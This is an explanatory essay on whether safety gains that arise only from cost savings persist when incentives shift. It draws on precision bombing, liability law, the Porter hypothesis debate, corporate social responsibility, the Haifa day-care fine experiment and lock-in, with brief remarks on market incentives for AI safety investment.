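# How durable are safety gains that come only as a side effect of cost savings?

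## What a side-effect safety gain is and what lasting would mean

According to the US Air Force's Air University, the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam withstood 873 sorties, in which at least 11 aircraft were lost, before US crews destroyed its western abutment with nine laser-guided bombs in 1972. More accurate bombs take fewer flights to destroy a target, and they are also less likely to hit people who live nearby.

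The Air Force would have wanted that bomb even if nobody on its staff had considered bystanders. The lower risk to bystanders is a *side-effect safety gain*, a reduction in harm to others that happens because the less harmful option also saves the actor money or effort. Such gains are common. A power company that switches from coal to cheaper gas emits less carbon dioxide, and a social network that removes abuse keeps its advertisers. Some AI developers now also defend safety features by arguing that customers will pay for them.

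The *saving* is what the actor gains, in money, time or effectiveness, by choosing the safer option over the more harmful one. *Outside harm* is harm to anyone other than the actor (economists call it an externality). The actor pursues the saving, and outside harm decreases as a side effect. The obvious worry is that bystanders may lose this protection when the saving shrinks.

### Norms, laws and mixed motives

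Outside harm can also fall because people think it should. A *norm* is a shared standard that people follow, at some personal sacrifice, because they think it right or expected. An observer may be unable to tell whether a norm or a cost saving reduced the harm. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri distinguishes norms from customs, which people follow because the behaviour meets their own needs, whatever anyone else does. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a custom in this sense, and so is using the guided bomb because it works.

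To show why the motive matters, Bicchieri imagines two people who both say that a wife should refrain from adultery. Anan thinks adulterers always get caught, while Dayo thinks adultery is a breach of trust. If they lived somewhere that adultery went undetected, Anan could easily stop holding this view, but Dayo wouldn't. A researcher who recorded only their answers would miss this difference.

Norms are not necessarily more durable than cost incentives. Many of the norms Bicchieri describes are conditional, meaning that people follow them only while they believe that others do, or that others expect it of them. If people lose that belief, they may stop the behaviour even if prices stay the same.

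Law works through penalties that a legislature or a court attaches to the more harmful option. The actor picks the safer option to avoid a fine or a lawsuit.

Real cases mix all of this together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The State of Precision Engagement* reports that 20 of the roughly 23,000 munitions NATO used in its 1999 Balkan air campaign caused collateral damage or civilian casualties. (This is a count of weapons, not deaths.) Accuracy presumably explains part of the result. But NATO's leaders were also desperate to avoid civilian casualties, and crews steered some bombs off course when civilians unexpectedly appeared in the target area. A bomb steered into a field destroys nothing of military value, so saving bombs or flights can't explain that choice. It must have come from a norm, the law, or fear of political backlash.

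Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the history of precision bombing. *'The most humane of all weapons'* (Goddard and Larkin, 2023) starts from the conventional account, in which elites and publics embraced the norm against hitting civilians and so pushed the US air forces towards precision. But an air force that already has accurate bombs can more easily accept a strict norm, so some of the influence could run the other way.

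A workable test for a mixed case is to imagine there were no norm or law and ask whether people would still choose the safer option for the saving alone. If they would, the gain is a side effect, however people feel about it. The useful evidence comes from occasions when the safer option costs more, because on all other occasions people would act the same way whether or not they cared about safety.

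Liability law is harder to classify, because its purpose is to make harm to others a cost to whoever causes it. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, sets out the mechanism. Suppose a firm spends $x$ on care, an accident happens with probability $p(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises, and the accident does harm $h$ to strangers. With no liability, the firm minimises $x$ alone and so spends nothing. Under strict liability, it must pay for any harm it causes, so it minimises $x + p(x)h$. Society would want it to minimise the same sum, so self-interest alone leads the firm to the socially best level of care.

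Avoided damages belong with law, even though they look like any other saving in the firm's accounts, because a legislature can abolish them without changing any market price. The damages a firm expects to pay can also be less than the harm it causes. If victims manage to hold the firm liable for harm $h$ only with probability $q$ (the source of pollution may be hard to trace), the firm expects to pay $qh$, and Shavell notes that a court would have to raise damages to $h/q$ to make up for it. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

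Protecting a reputation, by contrast, counts as a saving. A firm that avoids harming strangers because its customers would otherwise leave is saving money by respecting a norm that its customers hold. The saving lasts as long as the customers care and can see what the firm is doing.

### A decision rule

All of these motives fit into one inequality. An actor that already uses the safer option keeps it while

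$$d + L + n + k > 0$$

Here $d$ is the saving, $L$ is the penalties the actor avoids by staying with the safer option, $n$ is what the actor would pay to honour a norm, and $k$ is the *switching cost* of going back to the more harmful option once the safer one is in place. In the pure side-effect case, $L$ and $n$ are zero.

Suppose $d = 4$ and $k = 3$, in millions of dollars or any other unit. An *incentive shift* then occurs, which is a change in prices, aims, customers or rules that alters the benefit of choosing the safer option.

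| Fall in the saving | New $d$ | $L$ | $k$ | Sum | What the actor does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | keeps the safer option |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | keeps it |
| 8 | −4 | 0 | 3 | −1 | drops it |
| 8 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | keeps it |

*Durability* is how far incentives can move before the actor drops the safer option. This is the margin in the top row, which is 7 here. After a fall of 6, the safer option is already more expensive, and the actor keeps it only because going back would cost 3. A penalty of 2 would have raised the margin to 9, enough for the actor to keep the safer option after the fall of 8.

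The terms have to cover the same period. The actor pays a switching cost once, while a saving usually recurs every year. Suppose the −2 in the table is a yearly loss. An actor who plans one year ahead doesn't switch back (−2 + 3 = 1), but one who plans two years ahead does (−4 + 3 = −1). So if the shift is permanent, a fixed switching cost $k$ mostly just delays the switch back.

Margins are also hard to observe. An outsider who sees an actor use the safer option can infer that the sum is positive, but not how large it is. Margins of 0.1 and 50 look the same until conditions change.

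A recent trial, reported in Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley's *Safer Driving for a Price*, gives some idea of a thin margin. It tested an incentive scheme for safer driving among 203 Kenyan minibuses. Drivers cut their speeding by 29 percent and their harsh braking by 13 percent, but the improvements faded quickly, and the researchers conclude that lasting change would need sustained enforcement or stronger incentives. Although the scheme's designers cared about safety, the drivers took part for the pay. A driver who slows down has bought no equipment and can speed up again the next day, so $k$ is about zero.

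Many safety measures come by degrees, and there the same reasoning determines how much safety an actor buys. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models firms that build products on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and lose money when it misbehaves, through damaged reputation or regulatory penalties. Nobody in the model values safety for its own sake. Where the language model's provider has done little safety training itself, each firm tops it up to an effective amount of data

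$$s = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $b$ measures how much accidents add to the firm's costs, $A$ how strongly its profit responds to costs, $\lambda$ the price of a data point, and $\beta$ how fast accidents decline as the data grows. With $\beta = 1$ this is a square root. If $b$ drops to a quarter of its old value, because customers stop minding or a regulator stops fining, the firm settles for half as much safety data. Harm to anyone else matters only so far as it raises $b$.

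### Harm per use and total harm

The inequality is about an actor's choice of method, but bystanders suffer the total harm, which is harm per use times the number of uses. Suppose a new method cuts harm per use from 10 units to 4, and people then use it three times as often as the old one. Total harm rises from 10 units to 12, even though each use is still safer. The break-even point is two and a half times the old use. Economists call the extra use *rebound* when it happens because the method has become cheaper or safer per use. The same arithmetic applies to NATO's figure from 1999. At a constant rate of 20 in 23,000, a campaign with ten times the munitions would have produced 200 such strikes.

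Liability law can leave a similar gap, which Shavell describes as the difference between the level of care and the level of activity. Under the negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the courts require. A firm that takes the required care $x^*$ bears a cost of $x^*$ per use and pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It keeps expanding until the last use is worth only $x^*$, although that use costs society $x^* + p(x^*)h$. If care $x^*$ costs 2 and expected harm $p(x^*)h$ is 3, the firm goes ahead with any use worth more than 2, including those worth less than the 5 they cost society. Strict liability removes the gap by making the firm pay for the expected harm as well.

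### How incentives shift

A change in price is the simplest case. When fuel, labour or computing becomes more or less expensive, $d$ moves up or down even though nobody's goals have changed.

A change in the actor's aim is worse. The saving includes effectiveness, which depends on what the actor is trying to do. A guided bomb spares bystanders as long as its crew wants to hit something else, but Bales and Mutschler warn in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that precise weapons can also make coercion more accurate. A commander who wants to coerce people by harming civilians keeps using the guided bomb, perhaps more eagerly than before. The inequality still holds comfortably, but the method no longer protects anyone. A method is safer only for a given aim, so anyone checking durability has to ask whether it still reduces harm as well as whether the actor still uses it.

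The paying party can also change, even if prices and technology don't. A social network that moderates posts to please advertisers has less reason to do so once its income comes from subscribers. Even if the payer stays the same, it matters how much of the benefit the payer receives. In Tsoy's model, only the firms that use the language model bear the cost of accidents, and its provider profits from safety only by negotiating higher access fees. Those fees give the provider only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety investment, but one-to-one bargaining over fees doesn't produce that investment.

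Cost savings barely reflect rare harms, even when incentives stay the same. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does 10 billion dollars of harm to others, and its owner is worth 100 million dollars. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year. But the owner can't lose more than 100 million dollars, so the accident costs the owner at most 10,000 dollars a year in expectation, and by that calculation any precaution that costs more is a waste of money. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the owner couldn't pay them. Shavell (1984) weighs this problem, among other considerations, when comparing lawsuits with direct safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*.

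Preventing frequent harms may not save a company money either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. One of its examples is an AI system that people use to create non-consensual intimate images. The harm falls on the victim, who was never a party to the sale. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to expect that companies seeking profit would guard against those risks.

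### Four views of durability

Some people expect safety gains that come from savings to outlast those that depend on good intentions, because an actor needs no goodwill to keep saving money. Others expect the protection to end when the saving does, since nobody involved had any other reason to provide it. A third group relies on $k$ and $L$, and expects a gain to last once equipment and rules depend on the safer method, partly because the actor has already sunk money into it. A fourth view is that people use a method more when it gets cheaper and safer, so total harm may not fall even if each use does less damage.

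## The view that savings outlast good intentions

One argument for relying on self-interest is that norms take work to maintain. People have to teach them to newcomers and criticise those who break them, and many norms are conditional, so people may drop one once they think others have. Savings don't need this upkeep, because a plant manager who never thinks about the river still sees the monthly bill for chemicals. Shaw and Stroup (2000) point out in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?* that makers of drinks cans save $20 million a year for every 1 percent they cut from the aluminium in a can. They add that air pollution fell for decades before the US Clean Air Act because engineers wanted to burn fuel more efficiently, though they give no figures for this.

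A cheaper method also spreads without anyone having to argue for it. Suppose a firm makes a product for 90 dollars with a cleaner process while its rivals spend 100 with the old one. It can sell at 95 and take their customers until they copy the process or close. But rivals that ignore a norm can undercut a firm that spends extra to honour it.

Finally, a cheaper method can stay in use under leaders who despise its moral purpose. In the decision rule $d + L + n + k > 0$, the norm term $n$ depends on what people believe and the penalty term $L$ on what governments enforce. A new president or chief executive can change either quickly. The saving $d$ depends on prices and technology, so a leader who wants to return to the dirtier method has to pay more for it. Solar power is the usual example. It has kept growing in the United States under a government hostile to climate policy, while banks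 have left their net-zero alliances.

All of this assumes that people notice savings when they exist, and there is a long argument in economics about whether they do.

### Savings that firms had missed

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that firms often miss chances to save money, contrary to the economists' assumption that they would already have taken them. Managers have limited attention and poor information, and few of them have looked hard at what their waste costs. One piece of evidence is Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the reported lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet firms carried them out only after joining the programme.

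Porter and van der Linde conclude that strict, well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that partly, or even more than fully, offset the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. They reason that pollution is usually wasted material, which the firm has bought and then has to store, treat or throw away.

In their most striking case, a Dow Chemical plant used caustic soda to scrub hydrochloric gas and left the wastewater to evaporate in ponds. When federal and state rules forced Dow to close the ponds, its engineers redesigned the process to scrub with water first and caustic soda second. The change cost $250,000, saved $2.4 million a year, and cut caustic waste by 6,000 tons a year. Dow would have little reason to return to the old process even if legislators repealed the rules.

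In a smaller case, a plant owned by the manufacturer 3M spent $60,000 to switch from a solvent to water for coating tablets. The switch saved $15,000 a year in solvent, plus $180,000 in pollution-control equipment that the plant no longer needed. Presumably it would have needed that equipment only because of the law. The equipment saving put 3M $120,000 ahead at once, but without the law the company would have waited four years to get its money back, and many firms would turn that down. The plant would keep saving $15,000 a year even if the law were repealed, but the designers of the next plant might well choose solvent.

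The Porter hypothesis both supports and weakens the case for self-interest. Firms may keep a saving once they have found it, but they often need outside pressure to look for one. Competition can also supply that pressure, though not always quickly. Porter and van der Linde note that Western firms adopted Japanese quality management methods only decades after they had spread through Japan, when Japanese competitors had already devastated the Western firms in the market.

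### The critics' reply and the later evidence

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such offsets are special cases and tiny next to the cost of controlling pollution. A profit-seeking firm should already have made most changes that raise its profit. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they argued that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, it would be hard not to find a few that had gained. They also contacted Dow and three other companies from the list of successes, and officials at each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost.

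Their main figures come from the US Commerce Department. Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and got back less than $2 billion in offsets. Porter and van der Linde distrust such cost data because it is easier to count what a firm spends on a filter than what it gains from a better process. But even if the true offsets were ten times the estimate, they would cover only about a fifth of the spending.

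How common the savings look also depends on how researchers pick their cases. Porter and van der Linde cite a study in which INFORM, an environmental research group, examined 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 chemical plants and found that only one had raised costs on balance. But the plants had chosen to adopt these measures, so they had probably rejected most of the bad ideas already. Boyd (1998), in *Searching for the Profit in Pollution Prevention*, mentions an EPA study that evaluated a broad set of options at one large oil refinery. Most would have lost money, and only one beat the refinery's usual rate of return.

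Boyd studied three pollution-prevention projects, at Dow, Monsanto and DuPont, that had stalled or sold poorly. If managers overlook savings, cases like these should provide evidence of it. But he found that the projects had run into unsolved technical problems, weak markets and regulatory barriers. Three hand-picked cases can't settle the matter, as he says himself, but they suggest that some savings are harder to achieve than they look.

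Later research has split the hypothesis into two main claims: that regulation spurs innovation, and that this innovation more than pays for the regulation. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) finds good support for the first claim. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which pools 58 papers, reaches the same result for green innovation. Most of the firm-level evidence that Ambec and colleagues review goes against the second claim. In a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries, the innovation that regulation prompted improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules.

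Most studies compare rules and productivity in the same year, so they may miss later effects, since innovation is slow. One exception, a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but raised it by the third and fourth years, more than making up for the early loss.

Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, pooled over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect, though positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for firms. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, conclude that the benefits of innovation don't appear to outweigh the costs for regulated firms, but that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity is small. Results also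 vary with the setting. Dietrich Earnhart and a co-author found that tighter wastewater limits meaningfully lowered the profits of chemical manufacturers, the industry behind several of Porter and van der Linde's best examples. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes raise productivity in developed economies but do little in developing ones.

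Dow's windfall and the poor average can both be real. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which the returns to research are very uneven, so a few firms more than recover their costs while the typical firm falls short of recovering its own.

These studies test whether regulation pays, not whether firms keep a cleaner method once the regulation is gone. But they do limit how far the argument from self-interest extends. If offsets repay only a small part of what firms spend on pollution control, most of that spending depends on the law, and self-interest would protect only exceptions like Dow.

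Ambec and colleagues also review theories of why a firm might pass up a profitable change. In one, the manager keeps putting the change off because it takes effort now and the benefit comes later. In another, the manager knows what a new technology really costs and exaggerates the cost to the owners. In both cases the saving belongs to the firm, and the manager who makes the choice gets little of it.

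### Why people avoid unsafe technologies

Another argument for self-interest is that it limits the harm from accidents. People fly only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk, and if they are right, they are better off on average even though some of them die. So a technology whose accidents mainly hurt its own users can't easily make the world much worse. This argument doesn't apply to a virus that could escape from a laboratory, because most of its victims would never have used the laboratory.

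Even when a technology's accidents endanger outsiders, everyone involved has some reason to make it safer, and the more unsafe it is, the less reason anyone has to build or use it. We should therefore expect accidents to harm outsiders less over time. We can't expect the same of harm that a technology does when it works perfectly. A coal plant emits carbon dioxide even when nothing is broken, so its owner has no malfunction to repair. An AI developer has a reason to fix a product that misbehaves in front of customers, which is part of the hope behind "alignment windfalls", measures that are supposed to make AI both safer and more profitable.

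A little algebra shows where the argument holds. Let each use of a technology be worth $v$ to the user, and let it cause an accident with probability $p$ that costs the user $a$ and other people $h$. The user carries on while $v > pa$, but the world as a whole gains only while $v > p(a+h)$. People therefore use the technology although it does more harm than good when

$$\frac{v}{a+h} < p < \frac{v}{a}$$

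With $v = 10$, the range looks like this:

| Accident costs the user | Accident costs others | Net harm begins at | User stops at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 400 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 400 | 2.4% | 100% |

When most of the harm falls on the user, the range is narrow and self-interest is nearly sufficient on its own. The range widens as the harm to others grows. A user who also has little to lose, as in the bottom row, never has a reason to stop, however dangerous the technology becomes.

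Rivalry further widens the range of accident probabilities at which use benefits the user but does net harm. If an accident costs the user 100 and others 400, and each use now also brings the user 10 at a competitor's expense, the user will accept accident probabilities of up to 20 percent instead of 10. Net harm still begins at 2 percent, because the competitor's loss cancels the extra gain.

The technology also has to stay dangerous long enough to do serious damage before people make it safer. People usually learn from early accidents, but they can't if the first one is so large that nobody is left to make repairs.

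Nuclear weapons come close to meeting all of these conditions. A country that believes they prevent invasion will accept unusually high risks to have them, and much of the danger falls on other countries. During the Cold War, US policymakers weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness when they decided how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air. One of the bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want safer arrangements, but it couldn't build a less risky substitute for the bombers, and the United States ignored Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. Self-interest eventually led the United States to end the flights and rely on missiles and submarines, which served its military purposes better, but Denmark had no say in the timing.

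The argument also rests on the disputable assumption that safety is largely an engineering problem. Engineers can strengthen a bridge, but somebody still has to inspect it, and accidents such as Chernobyl had a lot to do with how people ran the plant. With nuclear weapons, much of the risk is that a leader launches them by mistake. A force that can launch faster leaves less time to discover a false alarm, so better engineering may not reduce this risk.

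### What the view predicts

If savings outlast good intentions, a change of government should make little difference by itself. People would keep using a safer method even if a new leader mocked its purpose, provided its price stayed the same. They would go back to the more harmful method if it became cheaper, even under a government that deplored the harm.

The prediction is hard to test because a hostile government can also change prices. If it puts a tariff on solar panels or subsidises coal, and people then switch back, that is consistent with the view, since relative costs have changed. It would count against the view if people abandoned a safer method because the politics had turned, even though that method was still cheaper for them.

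## The view that the protection ends when the saving ends

Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, describes a shopkeeper who could easily overcharge an inexperienced customer. But where there is a lot of trade, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. He treats his customers honestly because it is good for business.

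Kant's main point is that the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for his honesty. But he also claims in his preface that when people do the right thing without a moral motive, their good conduct is "only very contingent and uncertain", because the same motive will often lead them to do wrong. The shopkeeper's honesty is contingent in this way, since Kant limits the example to places with a lot of trade. Suppose the shopkeeper would gain 2 coins by cheating a child and lose 50 coins of future custom if people found out. Honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above 4 percent. The chance is probably higher than that in a small town where everyone talks, but maybe not at an inn whose guests never come back.

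On this view, a power company or an air force is in the same position as the shopkeeper. Once the safer method stops saving money, and going back costs little, it has no reason to keep that method. Someone who trusts savings could accept this and reply that large savings seldom disappear. One answer is that bystanders lack something even while the savings last. The other is that relying on savings can weaken the norms that would otherwise protect people once the savings end.

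### What bystanders lack while prices hold

The first answer draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). Hurley explains in a review of the book that Pettit separates thin goods, such as hearing the truth, from rich goods, such as honesty. A rich good provides the thin one robustly, meaning in a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. An honest person would still tell you the truth if it were inconvenient. An opportunist may rightly tell you the same truth today, but might lie whenever lying would benefit them.

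Pettit takes a comic example from Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*. Gwendolen believes that Jack is called Ernest and says she could not love a man with another name. Jack has all the affection he could want, but he is right to worry about whether it is love.

Applied to bystanders, the argument goes like this:

1. To respect people, an actor must be disposed not to harm them even in circumstances where harming them would pay.
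2. An actor who is moved only by a saving would harm them in those circumstances.
3. So this actor leaves bystanders unharmed but does not respect them.
4. Respect is worth having in addition to being unharmed.
5. So the bystanders lack something valuable even while the saving lasts.

Premise 2 is true by definition in the pure side-effect case, so most of the dispute is about premise 4. Imagine two villages, each downstream of a factory that keeps its waste out of the river. The first village's factory does this because it can sell the chemicals it recovers, and the second's because its owner thinks poisoning people is wrong. Both factories have the same tiny chance of poisoning the river in the next ten years, and the villagers are equally healthy. What does the first village lack?

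Pettit's answer is that the first village lacks security against another person's will. Its owner is free to reconsider whenever the finances change, while the second village's owner doesn't treat poisoning the river as an option. Pettit thinks people value this security even against very unlikely events, so the villages aren't equally well off even if they're equally likely to be poisoned. A critic can reply that people want robust protection only because it makes harm less likely. If so, the first village lacks nothing as long as the chemicals are almost certain to keep their price.

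The critic seems right about the villagers' health. Whether they lack anything else depends on how much they mind being protected only while it suits someone else, and reasonable people differ on that. The first village may also find it harder to plan because it can't see the factory's accounts, but the second has to judge its owner's character, which isn't easy to observe either.

Hurley raises a different doubt, arguing that people must value more in friendship than robust favours. If someone conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do you favours with perfect reliability, you wouldn't think you had gained a friend. This matters less for bystanders, who don't need the factory owner's friendship. A law that reliably stopped the poisoning would protect them about as well as the owner's conscience, and Pettit thinks that law should ideally back up respect. His argument therefore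 supports penalties as well as norms.

It also doesn't show that side-effect protection ends sooner. Robustness in Pettit's sense is about what an actor would do now if circumstances were different, not how long the protection will last. An owner who would refuse to poison the river at any price may sell the factory next year to someone who wouldn't refuse. Pettit accepts that such a disposition may not last. A factory could also keep a river clean for a century purely for profit if the price of the chemicals never fell.

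### Companies that behave well when it pays

In *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Market for Virtue*, the political scientist David Vogel lists many real changes by companies since the early 1990s that went beyond what the law required. Nike monitored working conditions at its suppliers' factories, for instance, and Home Depot stopped selling wood from old-growth forests. Vogel accepts that some executives may have been sincere, but he concludes that such behaviour is sustainable only if "virtue pays off", through customers, investors, employees or the avoidance of boycotts.

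Vogel calls responsibility a niche strategy that makes business sense for some firms in some areas, while others can prosper without it. Campaigners and customers, unlike a government, can't force a company to make an unprofitable choice, so in most cases the cost of responsibility has to stay modest. He also notes that some companies label things they were planning to do anyway, such as using less energy, as social responsibility. An outsider who took these measures as evidence of good values would misjudge what the company would do if energy became cheap.

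Aneel Karnani, a business professor at the University of Michigan, argued in his 2010 essay *The Case Against Corporate Social Responsibility* that appeals to responsibility are irrelevant when profit and the public interest coincide, because companies will do the right thing anyway. He expected such appeals to fail when the two conflict, because executives will rarely act against their shareholders.

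Both halves of this dilemma are too strong. The first depends on companies finding the savings available to them, and the firms in the Green Lights programme had not found theirs. A manager who cares about pollution may look harder for ways to save money by reducing it.

The second half treats all conflicts between profit and the public interest as if they were large. In an interview with Multinational Monitor, Vogel said that responsibility usually makes relatively little difference to a company's financial performance, because ordinary competitive pressures matter more. If so, many companies must be close to $d = 0$, where even a weak norm can determine which method they use. Suppose a company will give up at most 1 to honour a norm, and switching back costs nothing. It will keep the safer method if the saving falls from 4 to −0.5, but drop it if the saving falls to −4. Vogel's evidence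 fits a low ceiling on $n$ better than it fits Karnani's claim that $n$ hardly matters.

### The day-care fines

The second answer is more worrying, because it implies that incentives can damage the norms that people would rely on once the incentives end. The best-known evidence is a 20-week field experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini ran in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and reported in *A Fine is a Price* (2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract contained no penalty for lateness.

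For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres were the control group. The fine was small but not trivial. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

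The weekly counts give these averages for late pick-ups per centre per week:

| Weeks | Fine at the six centres | Six centres | Four control centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | no | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | yes | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 | yes | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 | yes | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20 | cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, but most parents still came on time. A centre with 34 children has about 170 pick-ups in a five-day week, so late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent of the total to 11 percent. If a norm kept parents punctual, the fine weakened it but didn't destroy it.

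In one of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations, parents had thought the teacher who waited was being generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they saw it as a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way when the price dropped to zero.

The decision rule shows how this could work. Suppose extra time is worth 12 shekels to a parent, so the "saving" from punctuality is $d = -12$. If the parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid imposing on the teacher, then $n = 15$, the sum is 3, and the parent comes on time. The fine adds a penalty of $L = 10$. But if the parent now sees lateness as a purchase, $n$ falls to zero, the sum is −2, and the parent comes late. Cancelling the fine lowers the sum to −12.

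The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information, and it requires no norm about teachers. Parents didn't know what a centre might do if they were often late, and they may have feared that it would expel their child. The small fine showed them that the owner was mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The same numbers work if the 15 shekels measure fear of an unknown penalty instead of consideration for the teacher.

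Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't rule out either explanation, and only the first supports the claim that prices displace norms. Four weeks of follow-up also can't show that the damage was permanent. They argue that four weeks should have been long enough for the old norm to return, because parents had needed only two or three weeks to double their lateness. But norms may well recover more slowly than they break down.

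### Later tests

A French town got the opposite result. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, fined parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell about 40 percent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They extrapolated the 2012 figure from the 11 centres with usable records. At those centres, late pick-ups from January to May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, although they rose at three of them.

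The town designed its fine differently. The charge rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from 1 to 10 euros per 15 minutes, and the town could exclude the children of parents who were persistently late. Parents had joined a working group that spent a year on the scheme, and officials justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, who had families of their own. Any of these differences could explain the result. The study also had no control group, and the town kept the fine during the period studied, so the figures don't show whether parents would have gone back to being late if the fine had been removed.

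A laboratory experiment suggests why results vary. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. On average, people performed equally well with no fine, a low fine or a fine in proportion to the extra work, but fines made selfish people more likely to do the task and considerate people less likely to.

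In these versions the fine went to the partner, so people could see it as compensation. When it went to the experimenters instead, the considerate people were more likely to do the task than with no fine. The researchers take this as evidence that a fine does harm when people can treat it as payment for permission.

Survey evidence gives less support to the Haifa result. When asked about imagined day-care pick-ups and tax returns, people recruited online said they would comply more if they faced a fine, and they showed very little sign of weaker social motives. Their answers returned to the baseline once the fine ended. These hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than what the Haifa parents did, but they count against the idea that a fine usually damages a norm permanently.

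These experiments also differ from side-effect safety gains because a fine comes from someone who disapproves of the behaviour, while a saving usually comes from prices or technology. A reward is a closer comparison. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee of 60 shekels. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

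So a company that promotes a safer method to its staff purely as a way to save money might weaken their other reasons for using it. If the saving then disappears, bystanders could be worse off than if there had never been a saving. But none of these experiments tested that directly.

### Norms can fail too

One objection to this view is that norms are also reversible. If the norm explanation of the Haifa result is correct, a small fine weakened a norm within a few weeks. Deschamps and Pénin describe punctuality as fragile because it is a conditional norm, which parents may drop if they see many others coming late without consequences. Someone who says that savings are unreliable therefore can't assume that norms last longer.

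But norms can be useful without lasting longer than savings, as long as the two fail at different times. Suppose a saving has a 30 percent chance of disappearing within ten years, a norm has the same chance, and either is enough on its own to keep the safer method in use. If the risks are independent, both fail in only 9 percent of cases. If the same events destroy both, they fail together in 30 percent of cases, and the norm adds nothing. So anyone who argues that norms add protection has to show that different events destroy norms and move prices.

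There is some reason to think that norms and prices can change independently. A fall in the price of coal doesn't by itself change anyone's opinion of pollution. And a new leader can attack a norm while prices stay the same, as when the Pentagon dismantled its civilian-harm programme.

Competition makes a safety norm less likely to hold independently of the savings. When the more harmful method becomes cheaper, the least scrupulous firms switch first and undercut the rest. The others then find the norm more expensive to follow and see that some rivals have abandoned it. If firms follow the norm only as long as others do, a change in prices could therefore make it collapse. Someone who acts from duty in Kant's sense wouldn't be swayed by what rivals do, but could still go out of business.

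## The view that gains last once equipment and rules depend on them

An actor may keep using a safer method even after the saving or norm that favoured it disappears. It may have bought equipment and trained staff for that method, and the firms that sell it may have persuaded a government to make it compulsory. Economists call this *lock-in*, where equipment, rules or interests built around an option keep it in use after its original advantage has gone. In the decision rule $d + L + n + k > 0$, equipment mostly adds to the switching cost $k$, skills and suppliers add to the saving $d$, and lobbying adds to the penalties $L$.

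### Why firms are slow to switch back

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays once to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product varies randomly. Both payments are hard to recover, so the firm gains by waiting to see where the price goes. It enters only when the price is well above the level that would cover its costs, and leaves only when the price is well below it. Dixit found that this gap, which economists call hysteresis, is significant even when the sunk costs are small.

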